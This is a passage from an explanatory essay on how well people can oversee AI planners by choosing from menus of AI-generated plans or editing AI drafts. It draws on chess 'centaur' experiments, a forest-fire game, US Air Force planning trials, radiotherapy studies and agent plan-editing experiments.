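Reviewers also disagreed with each other. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) re-examined the ratings of 98 ideas from the 2024 study. It split each idea's reviewers into two groups, most of which had only one person, and found that the two groups' scores correlated at 0.26 for novelty and 0.12 for feasibility. A rating's correlation with true quality can be no higher than the square root of its correlation with a second, equally good rating. A typical reviewer's r was therefore at most about 0.5 for novelty and 0.35 for feasibility, and could have been much lower.

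A different test gave similar results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which idea had performed better in each of 45 pairs from published papers. Five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Under the bell-curve assumption, pairwise accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 48.9% corresponds to an r of about −0.03. However, the pairs came from a deliberately difficult set, and 45 is too few to rule out an r of 0.4.

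Wen and colleagues also report that the best expert on each topic scored 60%, but they picked those experts using the same answers. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the average number per topic here, the best will score nearly 70% on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some experts could judge the ideas, and is a good example of the optimizer's curse.

Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. It scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs and 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs; the 77% corresponds to an r of about 0.75. Models without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same task. Such a model could advise a selector, but the selector would be relying on a second AI to judge the first.

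If r is only 0.1, choosing from a menu of five plans gains 0.12 standard deviations, and choosing from ten gains 0.15. The person still gets a roughly average AI plan, which may be much better than anything they could have written. A menu can therefore keep much of the AI's planning ability even when the person contributes almost nothing. Better AI systems would improve the options without necessarily making people better at telling them apart.

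Research ideas are probably among the hardest plans to judge, whereas a dispatcher can calculate a route's fuel use and flight time in advance. Anyone building a menu should therefore measure r on their own task, by asking selectors to rate plans and then carrying out or simulating a random sample of them, including rejected plans. With about 80 plans, an estimated r of 0.3 would have a standard error of about 0.1.

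### Generating plans that differ

Even a perfect judge gains little from choosing among near-duplicates. If the correlation in quality between any two plans on a menu is 0.9, the spread among them is only about a third of σ. Choosing the best of five such plans gains 0.37σ, less than the 0.56σ gained by choosing the better of two unrelated plans.

The obvious method, a k-best algorithm, tends to produce near-duplicates. It returns the k highest-scoring solutions, and a small change to the best solution often scores almost as well. In *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support*, the mathematician Althöfer compares this to a choice between a red Ferrari and a red Ferrari with an ashtray. He met the problem while choosing between chess moves that computers had proposed. One program's two best moves were often alike, and when two different programs each proposed a move, the moves were the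 same about 60% of the time, which left him no choice.

Language models repeat themselves too. In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the AI generated on each topic were distinct, even though it was given the titles of its earlier ideas and told not to repeat them. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as it generated more, so asking for more plans is not a reliable way to get different ones.

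Althöfer and Wenzel proposed a direct method. The designer defines a distance between any two solutions, and the algorithm looks for the best set in which every pair is at least a distance d* apart. Raising d* makes the options more different but usually somewhat worse.

Althöfer illustrates why this matters with the output of a 1990s route planner for a drive between the German cities of Jena and Magdeburg.

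| Route | Main roads | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | A4, A9, A14, B71 | 193.6 km | 2 h 37 min |
| Eastern with short cut | B7, A9, A14, B71 | 180.0 km | 2 h 37 min |
| North-western | B88, B180, B81 | 158.2 km | 2 h 44 min |

Suppose the menu has room for two routes, and the distance between two routes is the share of their combined roads that they don't have in common. A planner that took the two fastest routes would offer both eastern ones. Together these use five roads and share three, so the distance between them is 0.4. With d* set at 0.5, the planner would have to pair one eastern route with the north-western one, which shares no roads with either and so is at a distance of 1. The second option would then be seven minutes slower, about 4%.

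In return, the driver gets a real choice. If an hour-long jam on the A9 is missing from the planner's data but the driver has heard about it, being offered the north-western route saves the driver 53 minutes, because the jam makes both eastern routes take 3 hours and 37 minutes. A driver who cares more about distance than time also gets a route at least 20 kilometres shorter. But a driver who picked at random on a day without jams would lose three and a half minutes on average, so the wider choice suits people who have some basis for choosing.

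"Modeling to generate alternatives", a method from operations research, first finds the best solution. It then takes how much quality the user is willing to give up as a limit, and searches within that limit for solutions as different as possible from those already found. On the drive to Magdeburg, a limit of 5% would just admit the north-western route, but 3% would exclude it. The rationale is that any model leaves out some of what people care about, so the plan they would like best may score slightly below the model's optimum.

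Diverse planning, a branch of research on automated planning, has the same aim for sequences of actions. Its algorithms can compare plans by the actions they contain, the situations they pass through or how one action makes another possible. The designer has to decide which of these differences matter to the selector.

A poor measure of the distance between plans can produce a menu of options that differ only in ways that do not matter. Two flight routes may share no airways but both depend on a storm staying where the forecast puts it. For a dispatcher worried about the weather, a better measure would compare the conditions under which each route fails. Even with a sensible measure, a planner could steer the choice towards the plan it favours by pairing it with alternatives that are very different but bad.

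When the options differ, the selector needs to see how. Althöfer recommends marking the relevant differences between candidates instead of displaying each one on its own. For the two eastern routes, that would mean highlighting the short stretch where they diverge. This should reduce the time it takes to read a long menu, and it may also improve the selector's judgement if the planner highlights the differences that matter.

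## How much capability choosing from a menu recovers

From 1985 to 1997 the mathematician Althöfer played chess by choosing between moves that computer programs proposed. He was a good amateur, and by the 1990s the programs were much better than he was. With him choosing, they played better than they did alone, so his games are an early example of capability recovered above 1.

### An amateur and two chess programs

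Althöfer called his team 3-Hirn, German for "three-brain". On each turn, two different programs each proposed a move. If the moves differed, he picked one. If they were the same, he had to play that move, and he could never play a move of his own. Since the programs agreed about 60% of the time, he made about 16 choices in a 40-move game. Each choice was between two moves, so he contributed at most about 16 bits of information per game.

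The idea came partly from architecture, where a jury picks one of several competing designs for a building. Althöfer's *The "Dreihirn"* (1985) describes the first trial, in which he teamed up with two mid-range chess computers against eight club players. The team won 7 games and lost 13.

One of the losses shows that a menu can omit the best move and that the person choosing can pass over the better option. The team was winning by move 25, when a quiet rook move would have settled the game, but neither program proposed it. Three moves later, the programs suggested a knight move and a queen move. Althöfer chose the knight move, overlooking his opponent's reply, a queen sacrifice that won the game. The queen move would have been better because it left the position unclear.

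*AEGON news 2* (Whittington, 1996), a post to an online discussion group, listed the team's results up to that time. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Althöfer's rating was between 1900 and 1950, and the last column of the table is based on a rating of 1925.

| Year | Programs' ratings | Games | Team's rating | Gain over the better program | Capability recovered |
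|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | 20 | 1720 | 220 | – |
| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | 20 | 2100 | 300 | – |
| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | 8 | 2250 | 160 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | 25 | 2500 | 240 | 1.7 |
| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | 6 | 2400 | 140 | 1.4 |
| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | 6 | 2550 | 290 | 1.9 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | 8 | 2525 | 75 | 1.1 |

In 1985 the team was much stronger than its programs but about 200 points weaker than Althöfer playing alone, because the rules stopped him from using most of what he knew. By 1992 the programs were over 300 points stronger than he was, and the team was 240 points stronger than the programs.

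The figures for single years are rough, because a rating based on eight games can easily be wrong by 200 points. Across all 93 games, the average gain over the better program was about 220 points, in line with Whittington's estimate of 200 to 300. A bigger limitation is that Althöfer did the choosing in every experiment. He says selecting well takes time to learn, so a newcomer might have gained less.

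He also tried two variants. In "Double-Fritz with Boss", a single program offered its two best moves, so he had a choice on almost every turn. In "List-3-Hirn", two programs each listed their three best moves. The table gives the most important matches.

| Year | Arrangement | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 3-Hirn | Reefschläger, international master | Won 5–3 |
| 1995 | 3-Hirn | Lutz, grandmaster | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
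| 1996 | Double-Fritz with Boss | Timoshchenko, grandmaster | Won 4.5–3.5 |
| 1997 | List-3-Hirn | Yusupov, grandmaster, Germany's top player | Won 5–3 |

The 1997 match was in shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in rearranged positions. Althöfer had hoped to challenge the world champion in 1999, but after he beat Yusupov he could not find another opponent.

Althöfer's explanation is that people can make long-term plans but also make careless mistakes, while the programs of the time made few such mistakes but could not plan. By choosing only from the programs' moves, he avoided nearly all blunders and still did the planning himself. He also steered games against people towards complicated positions in which they might go wrong, and games against computers towards quiet ones in which long-term planning mattered most.

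If this explanation is right, the person's contribution should shrink as programs get better at planning. The explanation fits the results, but the matches did not test it. For example, nobody played a series in which a coin toss replaced Althöfer's choices, so some of the gain might have come from combining two different programs.

### When the engine is far stronger than the person

People could still help chess programs after the programs had become superhuman. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) describes eight "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could be people, programs or "centaurs", teams in which a person and a program analysed the game together and the person decided. A centaur consistently finished first. The centaurs were not limited to a menu, so their success shows what a partnership could do with more freedom than Althöfer had.

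To find out how such teams depend on the person who chooses, Shoresh and Loewenstein ran simulations with programs in every role. Maia, a program that learned from human games to play as people do, took the part of the human player. Its rating of 1900 is close to Althöfer's. Its partner was Leela, which learned by playing against itself. As in 3-Hirn, the team played any move the two agreed on, and a selector chose when they differed. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

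| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Expert selector | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Trained selector | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |

A selector that chose at random scored between Maia and Leela, so the gain in these games came from choosing well. Having two different sources of moves did not help by itself.

The expert selector was a strong version of Stockfish that rated both moves and chose the better one. At its strongest setting, it would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but it scored only 0.50 as a selector. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this was because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela had to do so. A brilliant move is of little use if the team won't find the follow-up. A menu of complete plans partly avoids this problem because each plan includes the follow-up, but a selector still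 has to consider whether the people using the plan can carry it out.

The trained selector started with no knowledge of chess and saw only the position, not the two proposed moves. It learned from the results of many games whether Maia or Leela was the better choice in each kind of position, and that was enough to beat the expert. A human selector might also gain more from learning where the planner tends to go wrong than from studying each plan more closely.

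Learning to choose well takes a lot of feedback, and what is learned may be hard to put into words. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to reproduce the trained selector's choices from 15 familiar features of a position, such as the number of pieces and possible moves. A neural network using those features scored 0.47. A simpler model that added up weighted features chose the same partner every time.

The oracle simulated how the game would continue after each move, knowing exactly how its opponent would reply. No real selector could do this, so the oracle's score measures how much value the menus contained rather than how much a person could expect to get from them. The trained selector achieved 36% of the possible improvement over Maia, and the best expert achieved 25%.

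All these results come from teams whose members were nearly equal in strength. Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent so that each version alone scored about 0.5. With the weakest of these versions, both the expert and the trained selector still did better than Leela alone. With the two strongest, neither did, and always choosing Leela's move would have done about as well or better.

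In the most unequal team, the oracle still made large gains while rarely using Maia's moves. A few of the weaker partner's moves were very valuable, but the other selectors could not identify them. If the same is true of people, someone working with a far better planner will occasionally be right when the planner is wrong, but will have trouble recognising when.

### Narrowing the choices in a forest-fire game

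In the unequal chess teams, half the options came from a much weaker player. The forest-fire experiment by Straitouri and colleagues avoided this by offering people only options that the AI rated highly.

The game takes place on a grid of 100 tiles. On each turn the fire can spread to neighbouring tiles, and a burning tile burns out after three turns unless the player puts it out. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

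The system builds a new menu on every turn:

1. The AI gives each burning tile a value, based on how well it expects the game to go if the player puts out that tile.
2. The system rescales the values so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0.
3. It keeps every tile within a distance ε of the best and greys out the rest. (It also adds a small random bonus to all but the best tile, so that tiles near the cut-off sometimes get in.)
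4. The player picks one of the remaining tiles.

Suppose five tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.4 and 0. Ignoring the random bonus, an ε of 0.1 leaves the player two tiles to choose from, and an ε of 0.15 leaves three. When ε is 0, the player has to take the AI's choice, and when ε is 1, the player can choose any burning tile.

The menu is therefore long on turns when several tiles score close to the best and short when one stands out. But the rescaling hides how much the choice matters. If all five tiles are almost equally good, the worst still gets a 0 and is left off the menu, although choosing it would do hardly any harm.

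The 1,600 participants played ten games each, with about 400 games at each setting of ε. At the best setting they did 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the AI, where "better" means a smaller loss. If unaided players lose 100 units, players with the menu lose 70.35. The AI must then lose 70.35 / 0.9769, or 72.01. This gives:

capability recovered = (100 − 70.35) / (100 − 72.01) = 29.65 / 27.99 ≈ 1.06

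If the percentages referred to tiles saved instead of tiles lost, the answer would be 1.11.

The 0.06 above the AI's level is less certain than the rest. The main analysis tried about forty settings of ε, picked the one with the best average and measured the gain in the same games. Picking a setting this way tends to overstate its gain, through the same optimizer's curse that affects the choice of plans. This bias hardly matters for a 30% gain over unaided players, but it could account for part of a 2% gain over the AI.

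Some evidence suggests that the smaller gain is real. Players also beat the AI at several other values of ε, and Straitouri and colleagues prove that average results change smoothly with ε, so the gain is unlikely to be a chance result at one value. When the researchers pooled the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But they may have chosen that range after seeing which values did best. Testing a new group of players at a value fixed in advance would avoid this problem.

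It would also help to compare the players with a computer that picks at random from the tiles left on the menu. If the computer did as well, the players' judgement would have added nothing. The players saw no more of the fire than the AI did, so any improvement must have come from choosing better among tiles that the AI rated as nearly equal, and a better AI would leave less room for that improvement.

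A person using the method is guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as either the person or the AI would alone, because the possible settings include 0, which always follows the AI, and 1, which leaves the person free. But the guarantee does not cover oversight. If people could only make the AI's choices worse, the best setting would be 0 and the menu would have only one item.

Finding the right ε also takes a lot of data. Straitouri and colleagues developed a search method that tests a few settings, discards the unpromising ranges and searches the rest more closely. They demonstrated it with a budget of 30,000 games, which they could simulate from the recorded results. An airline could do something similar if it had a good flight simulator and plenty of dispatchers' time, but it could not tune a menu this way on real flights.

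### What a narrow choice does to the person choosing

A one-item menu also affects how people feel about the work. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone had a problem, such as a low battery, and participants chose what it should do. Everyone saw six possible actions, but depending on the group, the AI left one, two, four or all six selectable, always including the correct one.

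People with only one selectable action made the most accurate decisions, because that action was always right. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with two or more, and the difference grew during the experiment. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous performed better. This could be because autonomy improves performance, or because people feel more in control when they are doing well.

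The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, so it provides little evidence about years in a job. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some started manipulating the data to influence the result. People who have no official way to change a decision may find an unofficial one, and then nobody can tell whether the planner or the person was responsible for the decision.

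Althöfer took some time to accept that he could not overrule the programs, but then found it a relief, because he could stop looking for moves and concentrate on his long-term plan. He suspected that people with bigger egos would find the restriction harder to accept. He also thought that a strict menu would waste a grandmaster's knowledge, as it had wasted some of his own in 1985.

Adding a second option to the drone menu would make people feel more in control even if the option was useless and gave them no more actual control. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, people with only one option would have caught none of its errors, and people with more options could have caught an error only when the menu included a better action.

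### Battle plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of trials called DASH, in which teams of software developers built AI tools for planning military operations. The tools generated "courses of action", or candidate plans for a commander to choose from. The Air Force's published figures show how quickly the tools can generate plans, but leave some doubt about how good the plans were.

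In the second trial, which involved matching weapons to targets, staff came up with three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). A press release by Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

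The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that relies on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. His account and the press release could both be right, since the plans people wrote may have had just as many faults. Henley gives no overall error rate, but says that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

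If 70% of a tool's plans are valid and faults are independent, a menu of five plans would include at least one valid plan 99.8% of the time and at least one faulty plan 83% of the time. An officer who thought to check the clouds, and so could recognise the faults, would nearly always end up with a valid plan, while one who did not would choose a faulty plan 30% of the time.

Two of the companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans in the time available, so something has to cut them to a short list. If software does that, the officer relies on software both to generate good plans and to keep them on the list.

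Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third trial 97% of the plans from the best AI tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved areas such as electronic warfare and protecting a drifting ship. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so its software could use it. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. The 97% is the best tool's score, so it probably overstates that tool's ability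 somewhat, and Henley gives no scores for the others.

The published results compare people alone with the AI alone. They omit the most important number for judging a menu, which is how many plans were viable when officers chose from the AI's suggestions. If 97% of those suggestions were still viable, picking a plan at random would recover all of the AI's capability, and picking perfectly would raise capability recovered only to 1.06. An officer could therefore lose much more by choosing badly than they could gain by choosing well. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which suggests she would have preferred to edit them.

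The Air Force has continued the trials, but later reports do not fill the gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) describes early signs of faster decisions in a May 2026 trial, but the analysis is still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a later round and gives no figures for viability.

### Choosing a treatment for a real patient

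Radiotherapy offers better evidence, because doctors have chosen between an AI's plan and a person's without being told which was which. A radiotherapy plan sets out how to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment* (2021), McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues compared the two kinds of plan for 100 men with prostate cancer at a hospital in Toronto. The AI based each plan on similar patients among 99 earlier cases.

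Half of the patients had already been treated, so the doctors' choice did not affect them. The other half were about to start treatment and would receive whichever plan the doctor chose. The figures come from UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), a hospital network statement, and UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), a report of a talk by one of the researchers.

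| | Patients already treated | Patients about to be treated |
|---|---|---|
| AI plans that were acceptable | About 90% | About 90% |
| Doctor chose the AI plan | 83% | 61% |
| Doctor chose the AI plan when it was the better one | 92% | 71% |

The AI's plans were equally good for both groups, but the share of cases in which doctors chose them fell from 83% to 61% when the choice affected a patient's treatment. Hospital Healthcare reports a p-value of 0.02 for the drop and says the researchers could not fully explain it.

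The drop made the doctors' choices worse, at least by the study's standard. The AI plan was better in about 80% of cases in both groups. If the human plan was better in the rest, the percentages in the table imply that doctors picked the better plan about 84% of the time for past patients, when the choice didn't affect treatment, and 73% of the time for new patients, when it did. Always taking the AI plan would have been right about 80% of the time, so the doctors did better than the AI for past patients but worse for new ones.

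This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and the doctors may have noticed things about their own patients that the study's measure of quality left out. The 2022 talk also suggested that doctors may have been biased towards plans they believed a person had made. They did not know the source of each plan but could guess, and they sometimes chose an AI plan believing it was human.

A small study of throat cancer found a similar pattern. In *A blinded clinical study* (van Bruggen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), reviewers preferred the AI-based plan for all 10 past patients, but for only 5 of the 8 patients in the prospective part. With so few patients, this difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07). Technicians could spend up to two hours improving the AI's plans, so the plans were not purely the AI's work.

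*Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (2026), by Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, describes automating the whole process for 22 patients in Heidelberg, including the time-consuming outlining of the tumour and organs. Doctors rated 86% of the automated plans acceptable. But when they compared each one with the conventional plan, they chose the automated plan 4 times and the conventional plan 11 times, called the two equivalent 6 times, and rejected both once.

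A doctor who saw only the automated plan would therefore have approved most of the plans that lost the comparison. The main objection was that the automated plans targeted too small an area, which is easier to notice next to a plan that targets a larger one. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that the software worked from a CT scan alone, while the people planning the treatment sometimes had other scans too. A conventional plan took 87 minutes to prepare and an automated one took 9, so a clinic that makes both for every patient gets a useful menu but saves no work.

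The AI's plans became the usual treatment in Toronto despite the drop. UHN says the software took about six months to build and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. By the time of the 2022 talk, doctors were choosing AI plans for about 80% of patients. The AI plan had been better in a similar share of cases in the study, but that doesn't show that doctors were choosing it in the right cases.

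## Editing a plan the AI has drafted

The battle plans that Lieutenant Nguyen called "80% solutions" needed fixing in places. Editing a draft allows such fixes, unlike choosing from a menu of plans. It lets people add what the planner did not know, but it also lets them damage a plan that was fine.

### From draft to execution

An AI agent, a system that plans a task and then carries it out, can share its draft with a person in four stages:

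1. The AI breaks the task into steps and records which steps depend on the results of others.
2. The person adds, deletes, rewrites, splits or merges steps.
3. A checker, either software or another person, tests the changed plan.
4. The agent carries out the plan, perhaps pausing for approval at each step.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) displays the AI's draft plan as a graph, with a box for each step and an arrow wherever one step uses another's result. The arrows show which later steps a change could break.

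The plan below adapts a task from an experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The user wants to pay $12,000 off a credit card and then find out what they still owe over the next 30 days, but has given the agent only the last five digits of the card number.

| Step | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the card | Last five digits | Full card number |
| 2. Check the debt | Full card number | Current debt |
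| 3. Pay $12,000 from savings | Full card number, savings account number | Payment |
| 4. Check bills for the next 30 days | Full card number | Amount still due |

Suppose the user deletes step 1 because they have already told the agent which card they mean. The other three steps still read well, but none of them can run without the full card number. Software that compares what each step needs with what the earlier steps produce would catch the problem immediately.

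Now suppose the user moves step 4 ahead of step 3, to look at the bills before paying. Every step still has what it needs, so the same software accepts the plan. But the amount due may include the debt the agent is about to pay, and the user could pay it twice. To catch this mistake, the software would need a rule that step 4 must follow the payment, even though step 4 uses nothing the payment produces.

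In the experiment, the AI itself made the first of these mistakes when its draft left out the search for the full card number. A checker that tested only the AI's draft would miss the same mistake if a person introduced it while editing.

He, Kim and colleagues measured how often local edits to a plan cause errors. They broke sound plans in 1,150 ways and gave a language model written instructions for each repair. When the model saw and rewrote only the affected part, 98% of its revisions passed a check that they still connected to the rest of the plan. But when the researchers ran the plans for arithmetic problems, only 55% of those that had passed the check gave the right answer, compared with 84% when the model rewrote the whole plan. When the repair was to add a missing step, the figures were 13% and 86%. The editor was a language model, but a person who looks at one step at a time has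 a similarly narrow view.

### People editing good and bad drafts

He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked 248 people to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations behind today's. Three of its draft plans were perfect and three had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans. About half of those who could edit, and half of those who couldn't, were able to correct the agent at each step as it carried out a plan. Each of the four resulting groups had about 60 people, and one group could change nothing.

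The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The table has two figures for quality after editing, the first for people who could edit only the plan and the second for people who could also correct the execution. The last four columns give the share of people who ended up with a correct result.

| Task | Draft quality | Quality after editing | No control | Edit plan only | Correct execution only | Both |
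|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. All three perfect drafts got worse, and on the alarm task, being able to edit the plan cut the share of correct results from 95% to 75%. The true harm from editing was probably slightly greater, because the researchers had excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

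Editing improved only the worst draft, which was for a user who wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, but its draft put both transactions in a single step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, and one click on a "split step" button would have started the repair, but only about 14 of the 121 editors got the right result, a catch rate of roughly 0.12. People might do better with a fault that depended less on a quirk of the software.

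These figures give a rough idea of when editing is worthwhile. For people who could edit only the plan, editing raised the success rate by 10 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by 20 on the alarm task. If every draft were like one of these two, editing would raise the overall success rate only if more than two thirds of drafts were flawed like the currency one. For people who could also correct the execution, editing added 13 points on the currency task and subtracted 7 on the alarm task, so the threshold falls to 35%. Two tasks are too few to set a general threshold, but the same arithmetic applies to any planner. Editing becomes less worthwhile as drafts improve, because fewer plans need repair and more are good ones that editing could make worse.

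Editing did little to correct misplaced trust. The researchers asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. On the tasks with flawed drafts, trust matched the quality of the plan for 3% to 21% of people who could not edit and 7% to 27% of those who could. People who could edit were less confident in the plans overall, but hardly any better at telling which ones to trust. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." People who could edit also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

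This measure overstates misplaced trust in one case. It counts anyone who trusted the flawed credit-card plan as wrong, although the agent got the right result from that plan 78% of the time. On the currency task, at least 80% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it, and their trust was misplaced because the unedited plan never worked.

Correcting the agent during execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could intervene at that point still got the right result only 23% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had no control.

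On the currency task, by contrast, people who could intervene only during execution achieved nothing, because the system gave them no way to add the missing transaction. An agent should therefore let people change the plan when the results reveal a gap. Nobody in the experiment did the tasks without the agent, so there is no way to calculate capability recovered.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

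Companies have long let staff overrule planning software, and field experiments have measured the results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose software decided which products to stock. Letting merchants override it reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing, where past sales are a poorer guide and a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

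Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied warehouse workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. Software specified which box to use for each order and how to pack it, and the workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes a worker had information that the software lacked. At other times the instructions were too awkward to follow exactly, so the worker took a larger box. Overall, these departures increased costs and packing time.

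The researchers then trained the software to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, down from 29.5%, and packed them 4.5% faster. A record of past edits can therefore improve a planner, provided someone works out why people made them.

### Drafted replies to patients

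Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor edits each draft before sending it. A reply is simpler than a plan, but it often tells the patient what to do next, and the doctor's task is much like reviewing a draft plan.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts. Twenty primary care doctors answered simulated messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of them sent the faulty reply unedited.

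Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes an early evaluation in which 7% of AI-drafted replies would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors caught a third of those, nearly 5% of all replies would still go out unsafe. This estimate combines figures from two studies, and current models may make fewer such errors, but it shows how much safety depends on the share of unsafe drafts that doctors catch.

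Reviewers can do much better in some conditions. According to *For the record*, a review of research on automated clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition is an easier case because a doctor who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain. A doctor checking an AI's reply may have to search the patient's record to verify a sentence.

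The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that is absent. In the currency plan, for example, every line was correct, and nothing showed that a transaction was missing.

### Who writes the outline

Another way to divide the work is for the person to write the outline and the AI to write the text. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, compared this arrangement with two others in an experiment on creative writing. On the first day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second day they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, in one of three groups:

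- In the confirmation group, the AI did everything, from ideas to editing, and the student could only accept or reject its work.
- In the outline group, the student came up with the idea and the outline alone. The AI then wrote and edited the story, and again the student could only accept or reject the text.
- In the copilot group, the student and the AI worked together at every stage.

Four people rated each story from 1 to 7. The confirmation group's stories scored about a third of a point lower than those of the other two groups, and its members were less satisfied. Stronger writers lost the most, since they had little chance to use their skill.

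The outline and copilot groups did equally well, so being able to work on the text brought no measurable gain in quality. A few early decisions about the plot seem to have helped as much as control over every stage. The experiment does not isolate the effect of editing, because the copilot group also had help with its ideas. Unlike flight routes, stories have no single best answer, and the students may have been better than the AI at inventing plots.

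Editing took longer with AI than without it in all three groups, although total writing time fell by 36%. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that students who had written less of the draft themselves needed more time to bring it closer to what they wanted.

### Editable plans in current agents

Several widely used agents now show people a plan before they start work. Two examples from He, Kim and colleagues are GitHub Copilot, which writes software, and Gemini Deep Research, which researches and writes reports. Both present the plan in a chat, where the user asks for changes in words and the AI rewrites it. Research systems such as Cocoa and Magentic-UI let the user add, rewrite or remove steps directly.

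To see how people combine these methods, He, Kim and colleagues gave 13 staff at an industry research lab plans that could contain errors. Their prototype let people edit the graph by hand, ask the AI to revise all or part of it, or have the AI split and merge steps. Participants thought a complete rewrite was easy to ask for but risky, because the AI might break something that already worked. Editing by hand gave them the most control but took the most effort. A typical user asked for a broad change and then fixed the details by hand.

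The more advanced tools, for revising part of a plan or restructuring it automatically, made the work feel easier, but the finished plans were slightly worse than the ones made with the basic tools. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. People inspected the intermediate results early on, but as they tired they began to accept anything that looked plausible. All 13 participants were familiar with language models, and with so few people, the differences in plan quality could be due to chance.

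### Two AI-planned drives on Mars

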